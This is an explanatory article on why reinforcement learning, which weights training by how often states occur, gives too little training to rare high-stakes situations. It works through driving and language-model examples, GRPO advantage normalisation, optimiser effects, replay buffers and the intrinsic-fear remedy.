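# Training weighted by how often states occur, and the neglect of rare high-stakes states

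## What does it mean to weight training by how often a situation occurs?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, more recently, language models. Most of these systems learn from the situations they encounter, so each situation affects training in proportion to how often it occurs. A situation that occurs once in ten thousand runs may get almost no training, even if a mistake in it does more harm than all other mistakes combined. Researchers have tried to correct this by replaying past dangerous situations, making rare events occur more often in training, changing the weight given to each situation or the goal of training, and deliberately searching for failures. Judging any of these methods requires knowing how much weight ordinary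 training gives a situation and where that weight comes from.

### A drive to work

A drive to work can be divided into steps of a few seconds. The driver is the *agent*, who learns and acts. At each step, the agent faces a *state*, such as a clear road, brake lights ahead, or a car stopped across the lane. The agent then takes an *action*, such as holding speed or braking, and receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The reward might be −1 for each step on the road and a very large negative number for a collision. The sum of the rewards over one drive, or *episode*, is the *return*. The *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to increase the average return.

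Many formulations also discount future rewards, so a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

How much of the drive does the agent spend in each state? Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, define the quantity that matters here, the discounted occupancy of a state s under a policy π:

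$$d(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid s_0,\pi)$$

In words: take the probability of being in s at each step, shrink it by the discount for that step, and add everything up.

As an example, suppose a drive has three states: clear road, brake lights and blocked lane. It starts on a clear road and continues indefinitely, with $\gamma=0.9$. Under the current policy, a clear road is followed by brake lights one time in 100, and otherwise it stays clear. Brake lights are followed by a blocked lane one time in 10, and otherwise the road clears. After a blocked lane, the road always clears. At step 0, the weight on the clear road is 1. Step 1 adds 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to the clear road and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 to the brake lights. The blocked lane cannot occur before step 2, which adds 0.81 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00081 to its weight.

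Nobody wants to continue that forever. Islam, Ahmed and Precup (2019), in *Marginalized State Distribution Entropy Regularization in Policy Optimization*, write the same sum as a recursion: the occupancy of a state equals the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the occupancy that flows in from other states (or from itself). For the drive this gives

$$d(\text{clear})=1+0.9\,[\,0.99\,d(\text{clear})+0.9\,d(\text{lights})+d(\text{blocked})\,]$$
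$$d(\text{lights})=0.9\times0.01\times d(\text{clear})$$
$$d(\text{blocked})=0.9\times0.1\times d(\text{lights})$$

The three numbers must sum to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, and multiplying each by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares.

| State | d(s) | Share | Share without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9.903 | 99.03% | 98.91% |
| Brake lights | 0.089 | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| Blocked lane | 0.008 | 0.08% | 0.10% |

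The last column is the fraction of time the agent spends in each state. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses this version for tasks without an end. Discounting lowers the blocked lane's weight a little further because the blockage never comes early in the drive.

These shares depend on the policy as well as the road. If the driver keeps a longer gap, so that only one set of brake lights in 100 leads to a blocked lane, the blocked lane's share drops from 0.08% to 0.008%.

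### The policy gradient theorem

Write θ for the adjustable numbers inside the policy (in a neural network, its connection weights) and J(θ) for the expected return. Training moves θ in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. By the policy gradient theorem, in the form that Sutton and colleagues proved,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The factor ∇π(a|s) is how the probability of that action changes with a small change in θ. The inner sum runs over the actions and gives the contribution of state s on its own. Because the action probabilities always add up to 1, raising one means lowering another, so only the differences between the Q values matter. With two actions, brake and hold, the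 inner sum equals ∇π(brake|s) times the difference Q(s, brake) − Q(s, hold).

The policy gradient multiplies each state's term by d(s), the state's occupancy. In the table, the clear road has about 1,235 times the occupancy of the blocked lane. If the action probabilities respond equally to θ in both states, the gap in value between braking and holding speed would have to be about 1,235 times as large in the blocked lane as on the clear road to contribute equally to the gradient.

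Rare emergencies such as collisions can account for a large share of the average loss because each one does so much damage. Suppose that one episode in 10,000 is an emergency in which the current policy loses 10,000, while a routine episode loses 1. Emergencies then contribute 10,000/10,000 = 1 to the average loss per episode, and routine episodes contribute 0.9999, so emergencies make up slightly more than half of the total. The exact average therefore still reflects the stakes when situations are weighted by frequency. Much of the trouble starts when training has to estimate that average from a limited number of episodes.

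### The same weight in value estimates

Many methods train a second function next to the policy, a value estimate $\hat v(s)$ that predicts the return from each state. It serves as a yardstick for whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. The standard measure of its quality is the mean squared value error,

$$\overline{VE}=\sum_s \mu(s)\,[\,v(s)-\hat v(s)\,]^2$$

where v(s) is the true expected return and μ(s) is the state's share of occupancy. In the example, an estimate that is wrong by 100 in the blocked lane adds about 8 to this error. An estimate that is wrong by 3 on the clear road adds about 9, so by this measure the second mistake is the worse one.

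If every state had its own table entry, the weights would hardly matter in the end, because training could get each entry right. Real systems have far more states than adjustable numbers, so improving the estimate for one state can worsen it for another. For example, a value function might have to give brake lights and a blocked lane the same number, when their true values are −10 and −1,000. Their weighted average, −91.7, gives the smallest overall error, but it is off by 82 for the brake lights and by 908 for the blocked lane.

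Sutton and colleagues train their estimate of Q this way, by following the policy and reducing the squared error at each state and action visited. Once learning converges, the estimate satisfies a condition that includes the same factor d(s) as the theorem.

### Nobody chooses the weighting

The weight d(s) in these formulas comes from the calculus in the proof of the theorem, not from a designer's choice. Sutton and colleagues start by differentiating the value of the first state. The product rule gives two terms: the effect of changed action probabilities in that state, and γ times the change in the value of the next state. The second term has the same form as the original problem, so they apply the rule to it repeatedly. Each round adds the effect of changed action probabilities in every state the agent might have reached by then, multiplied by the discount and by the probability of reaching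 that state in that many steps. For each state s, d(s) is the sum of these multipliers. Conveniently, the result has no term for the policy's effect on d(s) itself, which would be hard to compute.

The same weighting results from averaging over logged experience. Suppose a log holds N steps, n(s) of them in state s. Training computes one small correction per step and averages them. Grouped by state, that average equals the sum over states of n(s)/N times the mean correction in s, so each state is weighted by how often it occurs. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, drawing states in the right proportions takes no special procedure, since the states that the agent visits while following the policy already have them. Because the logged visits are undiscounted, discounting has to be added separately. The classic algorithm REINFORCE, as *Reinforcement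 Learning* (2024) presents it, does this by multiplying the correction at each later step by a further factor of γ.

A state with n(s) = 0 adds nothing to the average, however costly a mistake there would be. *Coverage* is whether the data contain a kind of state at all, which is separate from how much weight the state gets.

A designer can impose some other weighting. Naik and colleagues discuss this for never-ending tasks, where the choice determines which states the agent favours when it cannot act well in all of them. They see little sense in weighting by starting states, because a long-lived agent may never see those states again. Weighting by visited states needs no extra information. They regard any third weighting as extra information that someone has to give the agent, like the reward.

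### What training averages and what it draws

So far, the same distribution has defined the *objective*, which is the average that training tries to improve, and supplied the data used to estimate that average. The distribution that supplies the data is called the *sampling distribution*, and it can differ from the one that defines the objective.

Suppose a simulator can stage the earlier example's once-in-10,000-episodes emergency on demand, and the engineers draw emergencies half of the time. This altered distribution is a *proposal distribution*. To keep the original objective, they multiply each sample's loss by its *importance weight*, the true probability divided by the probability with which they drew it. The weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for an emergency and 0.9999/0.5 = 1.9998 for a routine episode. With losses of 10,000 for an emergency and 1 for a routine episode, the estimated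 average loss is 0.5 × 0.0002 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1.9998 × 1 = 1.9999, the same as before, even though half of the episodes are now emergencies. Without the weights, the average loss becomes 5,000.5, and the engineers are training for a different objective in which routine driving barely counts. They may want that objective, but choosing it changes the goal of training as well as the method of estimation.

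The distributions can also differ by chance. Corrado and Hanna (2023) point out in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* that a finite batch weights states and actions by how often they occurred in that batch, which may differ from how often the policy would produce them in the long run. In their example, a policy picks each of two actions with probability one half, and the actions have advantages (how far each beats the policy's average) of 20 and 15. Ten visits would on average give five of each. If the batch contains four of the better action and six of the worse one, the weights become 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 15 = 9, and training reinforces the worse action.

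Corrado and Hanna's remedy is to have the agent deliberately deviate from its policy and take whichever action it has taken less often than the policy prescribes. The resulting data match the policy better than data collected by following it. They prove that the observed frequencies of states converge to the policy's own if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy can reach every state from every other. The term "on-policy", which usually describes training on data that the current policy itself produces, therefore conflates how data are collected with how well they match the policy.

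### Contexts, prompts and responses

A language model fits the same scheme. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) define the state as the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far. The action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. The model receives a reward once, when the response ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that discounting is unnecessary because responses are finite.

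Occupancy becomes unusually simple here. Each action just appends a token, so exactly one route leads to any given context, and no context can occur twice in the same response. Write 𝒟(x) for the probability of prompt x in the training set and $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ for the tokens so far. Then

$$d(x,y_{<t})=\mathcal D(x)\times\prod_{k<t}\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

The weight of a context is the probability of the prompt times the probability that the model writes its way there from the prompt. (These weights sum to the average length of a response and not to 1. Where the model uses tools, the probability of what the tools return multiplies in as well.)

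This holds whatever the source of the reward. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a program checks the finished answer. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger teacher model grades the student token by token, but the student still learns only in contexts that it wrote itself. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates existing responses, the second factor is instead the probability that whoever wrote the examples arrived at that context.

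A context's weight is the frequency of its prompt multiplied by the probability that the model produces the response so far, so a context can be rare because either number is small. For example, a model might run commands on a company's servers. If one training prompt in 1,000 concerns a live customer database, and one response in 200 to such a prompt begins with a command that would erase it, that context has a weight of one in 200,000. The weight would be the same if the prompt made up one in 200,000 of the training set and the model always responded with such a command.

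The first case is mostly a *rare response*. Engineers can find it by drawing more responses to the prompts they already have. A set of 16 responses to a database prompt includes at least one such command about 8% of the time, and drawing 139 responses raises the chance to one half. This factor also changes during training, since a model that learns to avoid the command will write it less often. The second case is a *rare prompt*. Drawing more responses does not help until the prompt appears in a batch, and learning does not change 𝒟(x). Somebody has to think of such prompts and add more of them to the training set.

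Importance weights can correct the choice of token without correcting how often contexts occur. Large training systems generate responses with one piece of software and update the model with another, and Han and Hu explain that the two can assign different token probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. An importance weight, the ratio of the two probabilities, corrects for this. Weighting whole responses recovers the intended objective, provided the generating software gives some probability to every response the trained policy could write. But the whole-response ratio multiplies many small discrepancies together, so it can vary by several orders of magnitude over a long agent run. Weighting each token separately varies less, but it corrects only the choice of the next token and leaves the contexts distributed as the generating software visited them.

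Neither ratio contains 𝒟(x), so engineers who add dangerous prompts to the training set change the objective unless they also weight each prompt by its true probability divided by its probability in the new set. This weighting requires knowing the true distribution of prompts, which Han and Hu treat as unknown.

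## Why do rare, high-stakes situations receive too little training?

Maximising the average return is a sensible way to handle rare disasters, as long as the reward reflects each disaster's full harm. In the previous section's emergency example, the once-in-10,000 losses of 10,000 and the routine losses of 1 each add about 1 to the average loss, so an engineer who wants to lower it has about equal reason to work on either. Giving emergencies more weight than this changes the goal, for example to one that favours extra caution, rather than correcting an error.

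This view also has mathematical support. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) cite a theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that some single policy is best from every starting state, so learning to handle emergencies need not make routine driving worse. They also prove that gradient ascent eventually reaches the best value in every state if the gradients are exact, each state has its own adjustable numbers, and the starting distribution gives every state some probability, even if it is only 1 in 10,000.

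The proof doesn't bound the training time, though, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this time can grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. Real training also doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because it estimates gradients from samples and uses one network for all states. The reward may leave out part of the harm. Correction slows down as failures become rare, and some states never come up. Each of these five causes can lead to neglect on its own, so fixing one may leave the others in place.

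### Most batches contain no emergency

Suppose that each update uses a batch of 1,000 episodes. About 90% of batches (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) contain no emergency and have an average loss of 1. About 9% contain one emergency and have an average loss of about 11, and roughly one batch in 200 contains two or more. The average over many batches is the correct value of 2, but any single batch gives either half that value or more than five times it.

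So the estimate is unbiased but noisy. The loss of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 100. Reducing the standard error of the average loss to 10% of that average takes 250,000 episodes, which contain about 25 emergencies.

The gradient has the same problem. Suppose the reward is zero except in an event of probability ε. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that, in any direction, the average of the single-episode gradient estimates is at most √ε times their typical size (the root mean square). For the part of the loss that comes from emergencies, √ε is 0.01. Averaging 1,000 episodes raises this limit to about 0.32, so the noise is still at least three times as large as the signal.

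Small updates reduce the problem. Ten successive batches with small steps act much like one batch of 10,000, so a large correction from one batch can make up for its absence in the other nine. This works only if the correction lasts until the next emergency. The updates between emergencies adjust the same network for routine driving, which could undo the correction, and agents that learn by Q-learning (explained below) can forget catastrophes they no longer encounter.

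### One network has to serve every state

The trade-off between states that affected value estimates in the previous section also affects policies. Suppose the car's policy cannot distinguish a concrete block in the road from an empty cardboard box. A box appears in one episode in 50, and braking hard for it incurs a penalty of 100 because of the traffic behind. The block is the emergency that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, and hitting it incurs a penalty of 10,000. A policy that brakes for both loses 2 per episode on average, while a policy that brakes for neither loses 1. Training to maximise the average return therefore teaches the car not to brake. A policy that could distinguish the two would avoid both losses.

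According to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021), this trade-off disappears if the policy can match its target in every state. The weighting of states then "plays almost no role" and only has to be positive everywhere.

The trade-off in the example accounts for how bad each mistake is, but many training losses do not. Imitation learning usually scores a policy by how much probability it gives to the demonstrated action, however bad a wrong action would be. An imitation loss would count boxes 200 times as much as blocks, because they are 200 times as common. The squared value error from the previous section has a similar flaw, since it measures only how far off a prediction is.

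Chan and colleagues observe that algorithms seem to work reasonably well without careful control of the weighting, possibly because large networks can represent good behaviour in almost all states. If so, limited capacity would matter less for today's biggest models. But they also point to counterexamples in which a poor weighting leads training to a poor solution, and to work by Kakade and Langford indicating that a more even weighting can be much better when samples are limited. They consider which weighting is best an open question.

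### Errors in rare states can spread to common ones

Even if a network can represent the right values in every state, it may fail to learn them by *bootstrapping*, which means computing the target for one state from its own estimate for the next. Q-learning, the best-known such method, moves the estimate for an action toward the immediate reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

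*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) attributes the failure to a lack of *corrective feedback*. In a single-step task, an agent that overrates an action will take it, observe the real reward and lower its estimate, so it collects the data it needs to correct its error. With bootstrapping, the agent compares its estimate for one state largely with its estimate for the next. If the second estimate is wrong, more visits to the first state do not help. In the drive from the previous section, the value of seeing brake lights depends on the value of a blocked lane. The agent sees brake lights much more often than a blocked lane, but as long as its estimate for the blocked lane is wrong, each visit to brake lights trains the network toward a wrong target.

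Their smallest example is a tree with seven states. The agent starts at the root, chooses between two branches twice, and receives a reward at one of four leaves. The network shares parameters between some states, so changing one estimate changes others. Each leaf gets fewer visits than the states above it, although only the leaves provide information about rewards. Q-learning copies wrong leaf values upward, and because of the shared parameters, these updates also damage estimates that were already correct, so it does not converge. Updating the leaves first, then the states above them, and finally the root gives the right values within a few rounds.

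Kumar and colleagues also prove that learning can be extremely slow. They construct tasks with $2^H$ states in which the network's features can represent the correct values almost perfectly. Even so, the number of update rounds Q-learning needs with on-policy data grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$, if it converges at all. For γ = 0.9, going from H = 50 to H = 100 multiplies that bound by almost 200. Adding the data from all earlier policies does not remove the bound.

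In experiments on small tasks, the algorithm received every possible transition and only the weights on those transitions varied, which rules out bad luck in sampling. With on-policy weights, the error in the values fell quickly and then levelled off well above zero, even though the network could represent the correct values. With the weights of a replay buffer (a store of past experience), training settled on wrong values less often but became unstable.

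The DisCor algorithm estimates how much error has built up in each target and gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), written by the researchers who proposed DisCor, reports success rates about 50% higher on average than a standard algorithm's on six simulated robot tasks. These tests measured ordinary task success, not rare accidents. DisCor's weights also ignore how high the stakes are in a state, and reweighting can't help with transitions that are missing from the data.

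### The update can lose the size of the loss

The argument for the average return assumes that a loss of 10,000 enters the update at its full size, but several common techniques prevent this.

The simplest reason is *reward clipping*, in which engineers limit rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. If the lowest allowed reward is −10, an emergency counts as a loss of 10 and adds only 0.001 to the average loss. Its share of the total drops from about half to 0.1%.

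A *reward model*, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge, can have the same effect without any clipping. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. These labels reflect how consistently people reject a response, but not how much harm it would do. A rude answer and a command that erases a customer database may get similar scores if nearly everyone rejects both. Limiting the range of the scores also limits the penalty for any failure, however severe.

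Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which is now a standard method for training reasoning models, discards the cost in another way. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. The algorithm then computes each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

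Suppose that seven of eight responses get a reward of 0 and the eighth is a failure that costs c. The mean is −c/8, so the failure lies 7c/8 below it. The standard deviation is c√7/8. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\hat A_{\text{fail}}=\frac{-7c/8}{c\sqrt7/8}=-\sqrt7\approx-2.65$$

Suppose seven of eight responses to a prompt receive the same reward and the eighth fails. Normalizing the rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. The failure gets an advantage of −2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1,000 below the others, and each of the other responses gets about +0.38. An eighth response that is only slightly worse than the others also gets −2.65.

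GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards does help with rare failures. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that for right-or-wrong rewards, it gives more relative weight to prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. In their simulated training run, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without the division.

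That benefit does not make up for a lost cost. Compare a common failure, which happens in half of the responses to one prompt and costs 1, with a rare failure, which happens in one response in 10,000 to another prompt. In the simplest case that Bay and Yearick analyse, one adjustable number per prompt sets the probability of failure. For groups of eight, their formulas give the following average gradients for the rare failure, relative to the common one:

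| Method | Rare failure costs 1 | Rare failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the division | 1/2,500 | 4 |
| With the division (GRPO) | 1/1,750 | 1/1,750 |

When both failures have the same penalty, the division slightly increases the rare failure's gradient relative to the common one's, but when the rare failure's penalty is 10,000, the division makes that relative gradient about 7,000 times smaller.

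A group in which every response gets the same reward gives no gradient, because every reward equals the mean. If the model fails once in 10,000 responses, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a failure. The problem can be worse when the prompt itself describes an emergency. If all eight responses get a reward of −10,000, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group with the lowest total reward in the run. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation does not help, because subtracting the mean is enough to remove the signal.

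Groups often give no gradient because every attempt has the same result. Bay and Yearick examined one language model's recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would on average give no gradient. With groups of 64, this falls to 17%, but for 11% of the problems all 64 recorded attempts had the same result.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies dividing by each prompt's standard deviation as a source of bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this step. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the proportions between prompts in that batch. A single emergency among 1,000 otherwise equal episodes would then get an advantage of about −32, which is much larger in magnitude than −2.65 but still does not depend on how bad the outcome is.

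The evidence on whether the division hurts in practice is mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied responses without it when a reward model supplies noisy scores, but little difference when rewards are sparse and free of noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. With the division, an item named by one person in 40 can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One model's training broke down under this reward, but another model trained well once the developers also controlled the length of its lists. Neither paper tested rare disasters, so neither shows how much it matters when the division removes information about a disaster's severity.

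The *optimiser*, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the network, can also reduce the effect of a rare loss. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each gradient by a running average of the size of recent gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example with a single number x between −1 and 1. Every third gradient has a large value C and pushes x down, while the other two have size 1 and push it up. As long as C is greater than 2, the best value of x is −1. With one setting that gives the running average a very short memory, Adam shrinks the large gradient by a factor of almost C, and x ends up at +1, the worst possible value.

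Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is some problem on which Adam fails in this way. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) argues that suitable settings can avoid the failure without changing the algorithm. The recommended memory is about 1,000 updates. In the emergency example, about one update in ten contains an emergency, so Adam scales updates with and without emergencies similarly and largely preserves their proportions. If emergencies came once in 100,000 updates, Adam would preserve less of their influence because, ignoring momentum, even a very large gradient could then move a number by at most about 32 times the nominal step size.

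### Correction slows down as failures become rare

An on-policy learner gets its examples of failure from its own behaviour, so it has fewer of them as it improves. For a policy that gives each action in each state its own adjustable number, Agarwal and colleagues write the gradient for action a in state s as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

Here d(s) is the state's share of occupancy, and A(s,a) is the action's advantage over the policy's average. The gradient for a disastrous action can shrink toward zero even while its advantage remains large and negative, because the policy hardly ever takes that action.

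The slowdown is easy to calculate when there are two actions and one adjustable number. Let q be the probability of the disastrous action and c its penalty. When q is small, the gradient is proportional to cq. Changing the number changes q by an amount proportional to q, so q falls at a rate proportional to cq², and 1/q rises at a steady rate. Going from one failure in 10,000 to one in 20,000 therefore takes 100 times as long as going from one in 100 to one in 200. A larger penalty speeds up both steps by the same factor.

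Chan and colleagues cite a proof by Mei and colleagues for policies with separate numbers for each state. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the distance from the best return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and no faster rate is possible. Adding a bonus for random behaviour makes the rate exponential, but the resulting policy still gives every action some probability, including disastrous ones.

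Language models have an additional way to learn, because an update to one response also changes the probability of others. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that training directly reduces the probability of a bad response only if the model produces it. Otherwise, the probability falls only if good responses gain probability at its expense or the model generalises from similar failures. In the paper's small test, standard methods reduced the probability of offensive words quickly at first, but hardly at all after that.

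GRPO's silent groups add to the slowdown. In Bay and Yearick's simulated run, the share of silent groups rose toward 100% as the model mastered more prompts. DAPO, which replaces silent groups with new ones, learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

Some of this slowdown is reasonable. A failure that has become half as likely does half as much harm on average, and the engineers may have better uses for their computing time. But the remaining probability may still be too high for the scale at which people use the system. Zhao and colleagues point out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries. A failure that happens once in a million responses would then happen 1,000 times per billion, and a training run may produce too few examples of it to make it any rarer.

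### Some states never appear in training

A state that training never reaches contributes nothing to the gradient. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on language models as local improvement, because it changes behaviour in the contexts that the current model reaches. If the model never writes a certain beginning, training does not directly affect what it would write next. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), likewise concludes that on-policy learning does not reliably add behaviour that the model almost never shows. Exploration or earlier training on other data has to make such behaviour appear first. Generalisation may still produce good behaviour in an unseen context, but training cannot test it there.

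Giving more weight to existing data cannot supply states that the data lacks. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (2026) tests this on GFlowNets, which are models that learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to a score. In a task where acceptable objects were rare, two methods that added states the model would not have visited by itself both reached about 100% coverage. Two other methods only reweighted states the model had already visited, and they did no better than plain on-policy training. The training loss did not reveal this failure, because a model that produces only useless objects can have a loss of zero on its own samples.

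Agarwal and colleagues define a measure of how badly the training data miss important states, the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. Let d*(s) be the share of time that the best policy spends in state s under the conditions that matter, and let μ(s) be the probability that a training episode starts in s. The coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$\max_s \frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

A coefficient of 1,000 means that for some state, the best policy's share of time is 1,000 times the probability of starting there in training. If training never starts in a state that the best policy visits, the coefficient is infinite. A related version replaces μ(s) with d(s), the share of time that the current policy spends in s during training. For policies whose adjustable numbers are the action probabilities themselves, Agarwal and colleagues prove that

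$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)}\times\text{(largest gain that the gradient predicts)}$$

The shortfall is the difference between the best possible return and the current one. When the ratio is small, a tiny gradient means that the shortfall is small, but when the ratio is large, the gradient may be tiny only because the policy rarely visits the states where it could improve.

They show how extreme this can get with a chain of H + 2 states. Each state offers four actions, only one of which leads toward the far end, where the only reward is. Suppose the policy sometimes takes every action, so it can reach every state, but gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in each state. The ratio is then at least of order $4^H$, and for long enough chains the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$. With H = 600, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$, although the policy's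 return is at least 75 below the best possible.

This result concerns exact gradients, so it is separate from the sampling problem. With sampled episodes, the estimated gradient would almost always be exactly zero. Following the gradient from the current policy fails on the chain, but Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms designed to explore can solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

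The *natural policy gradient* rescales the update, which cancels d(s) when each state has its own adjustable numbers. The policy then changes in each reachable state at a rate that does not depend on how often it visits that state, and the number of updates needed no longer depends on the mismatch coefficient. This requires knowing the advantages exactly, even in states the policy almost never visits. If a shared network can only approximate them, the mismatch coefficient multiplies the approximation error.

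### Rare in the world, avoided by the policy, or rare only in training

The mismatch ratio also helps to separate three situations that look the same in a training log.

Some states are rare because the environment seldom produces them. If emergencies make up one episode in 10,000 both in training and in use, and no policy can change that, the ratio of their share in use to their share in training is about 1. The average return then gives them the right weight, and the main dangers are noisy estimates and a reward that leaves out part of the harm. More episodes help, as does a simulator that can produce emergencies on demand. But for a guarantee about behaviour within emergencies, only those episodes count. Their share is then 1, compared with 0.0001 in training, so the ratio is about 10,000.

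Other states are rare because the policy avoids them. A car that keeps a long distance from the car ahead rarely faces a blocked lane, so it gets little practice at handling one. If the best policy would avoid the state too, the ratio is low and the missing practice does little harm, at least until another driver cuts in and closes the gap. In the chain, however, the policy avoids the states where the best policy would collect its reward. Running more episodes with the same policy helps little in either case, because it mostly produces more of the same states. Engineers can instead start some episodes in the avoided state.

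Finally, a state can be rare in training but common in use. In the previous section's example, one training prompt in 1,000 was about a live customer database. At a company that uses the model to manage its databases, such prompts might make up one in five, which is 200 times their share in training. A user who searches for a prompt that makes the model misbehave can raise this ratio much further by sending that prompt repeatedly. In these cases, the average return in training weights situations by the wrong frequencies, and collecting more episodes from the same prompts only makes the estimate of that average more precise.

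## Does storing and replaying dangerous experience help?

Engineers can save the record of an emergency and train the agent on it many times. This helps when emergencies are otherwise too rare to learn from, or when the agent forgets them. But the agent must first experience the emergency, and the usual rules choose what to replay by how wrong a prediction was, not by how much harm followed.

A *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The best-known system that uses one is DQN (Deep Q-Network), a version of Q-learning with a neural network that learned to play Atari video games. According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015), DQN keeps the last million transitions. After every four new ones, it draws 32 at random and updates the network on them, so it uses each transition eight times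 on average. Q-learning can reuse old transitions because its target depends on the reward and the next state, whichever policy chose the action.

Drawing stored experience at random leaves rare states as rare in training as they are in the buffer. If an episode lasts 100 steps, a buffer of one million steps covers 10,000 episodes. In the emergency example, that buffer holds one emergency on average, and about 37% of the time it holds none. When it holds one, training uses the decisive transition about eight times in eight million draws.

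### Agents forget the catastrophes they avoid

Once an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, no new examples of it enter the buffer, and the old ones drop out. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe how updates for other states then shift the network's estimates until the dangerous action has a high estimated value again. The agent returns to it, suffers the catastrophe and learns to avoid it again. A large negative reward doesn't prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the transition. Keeping every transition doesn't prevent it either, because catastrophes become a vanishing share of the data. An agent with a separate table entry for each state would avoid the problem, because updating one entry doesn't change the others.

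In the simple game Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of similar size, and earns a reward equal to the position. If the player passes 1, it falls off and the episode ends. The best policy is to move right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. DQN quickly learns to stay on the hill, but with further training it ends up always moving right. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DQN settles into a constant rate of failures.

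Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Cliffworld, a grid with a large penalty for stepping off a cliff. Individual runs with uniform replay periodically collapsed, some of them late in training, but the average over 100 runs showed only a small blip. Panahi and colleagues did not trace the collapses to forgetting.

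### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues propose a remedy called *intrinsic fear*, which requires engineers to recognise a catastrophe after it has happened, but not to predict it.

1. The agent acts as usual and stores its transitions in an ordinary replay buffer.
2. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the algorithm copies the last $k_r$ states into a *danger buffer* and the earlier ones into a *safe buffer*. The number $k_r$ is the *fear radius*.
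3. After each step, the algorithm trains a second network, the *fear model* F, on a batch that comes half from each buffer. F(s) estimates the probability that state s leads to catastrophe within $k_r$ steps.
4. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the Q-learning target, which becomes (with discounting left out, as in the paper)

$$y=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

The *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty and grows from zero to its full value early in training.

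The danger buffer keeps everything stored in it, which is practical because catastrophes are few. Half of each batch comes from this buffer, so the weight of dangerous states in training no longer depends on how often they occur. But the fear model then overestimates the danger, because nothing corrects for the altered proportions. A state that looks equally typical of both buffers gets a score of 0.5, even if only one state in 10,000 precedes a catastrophe.

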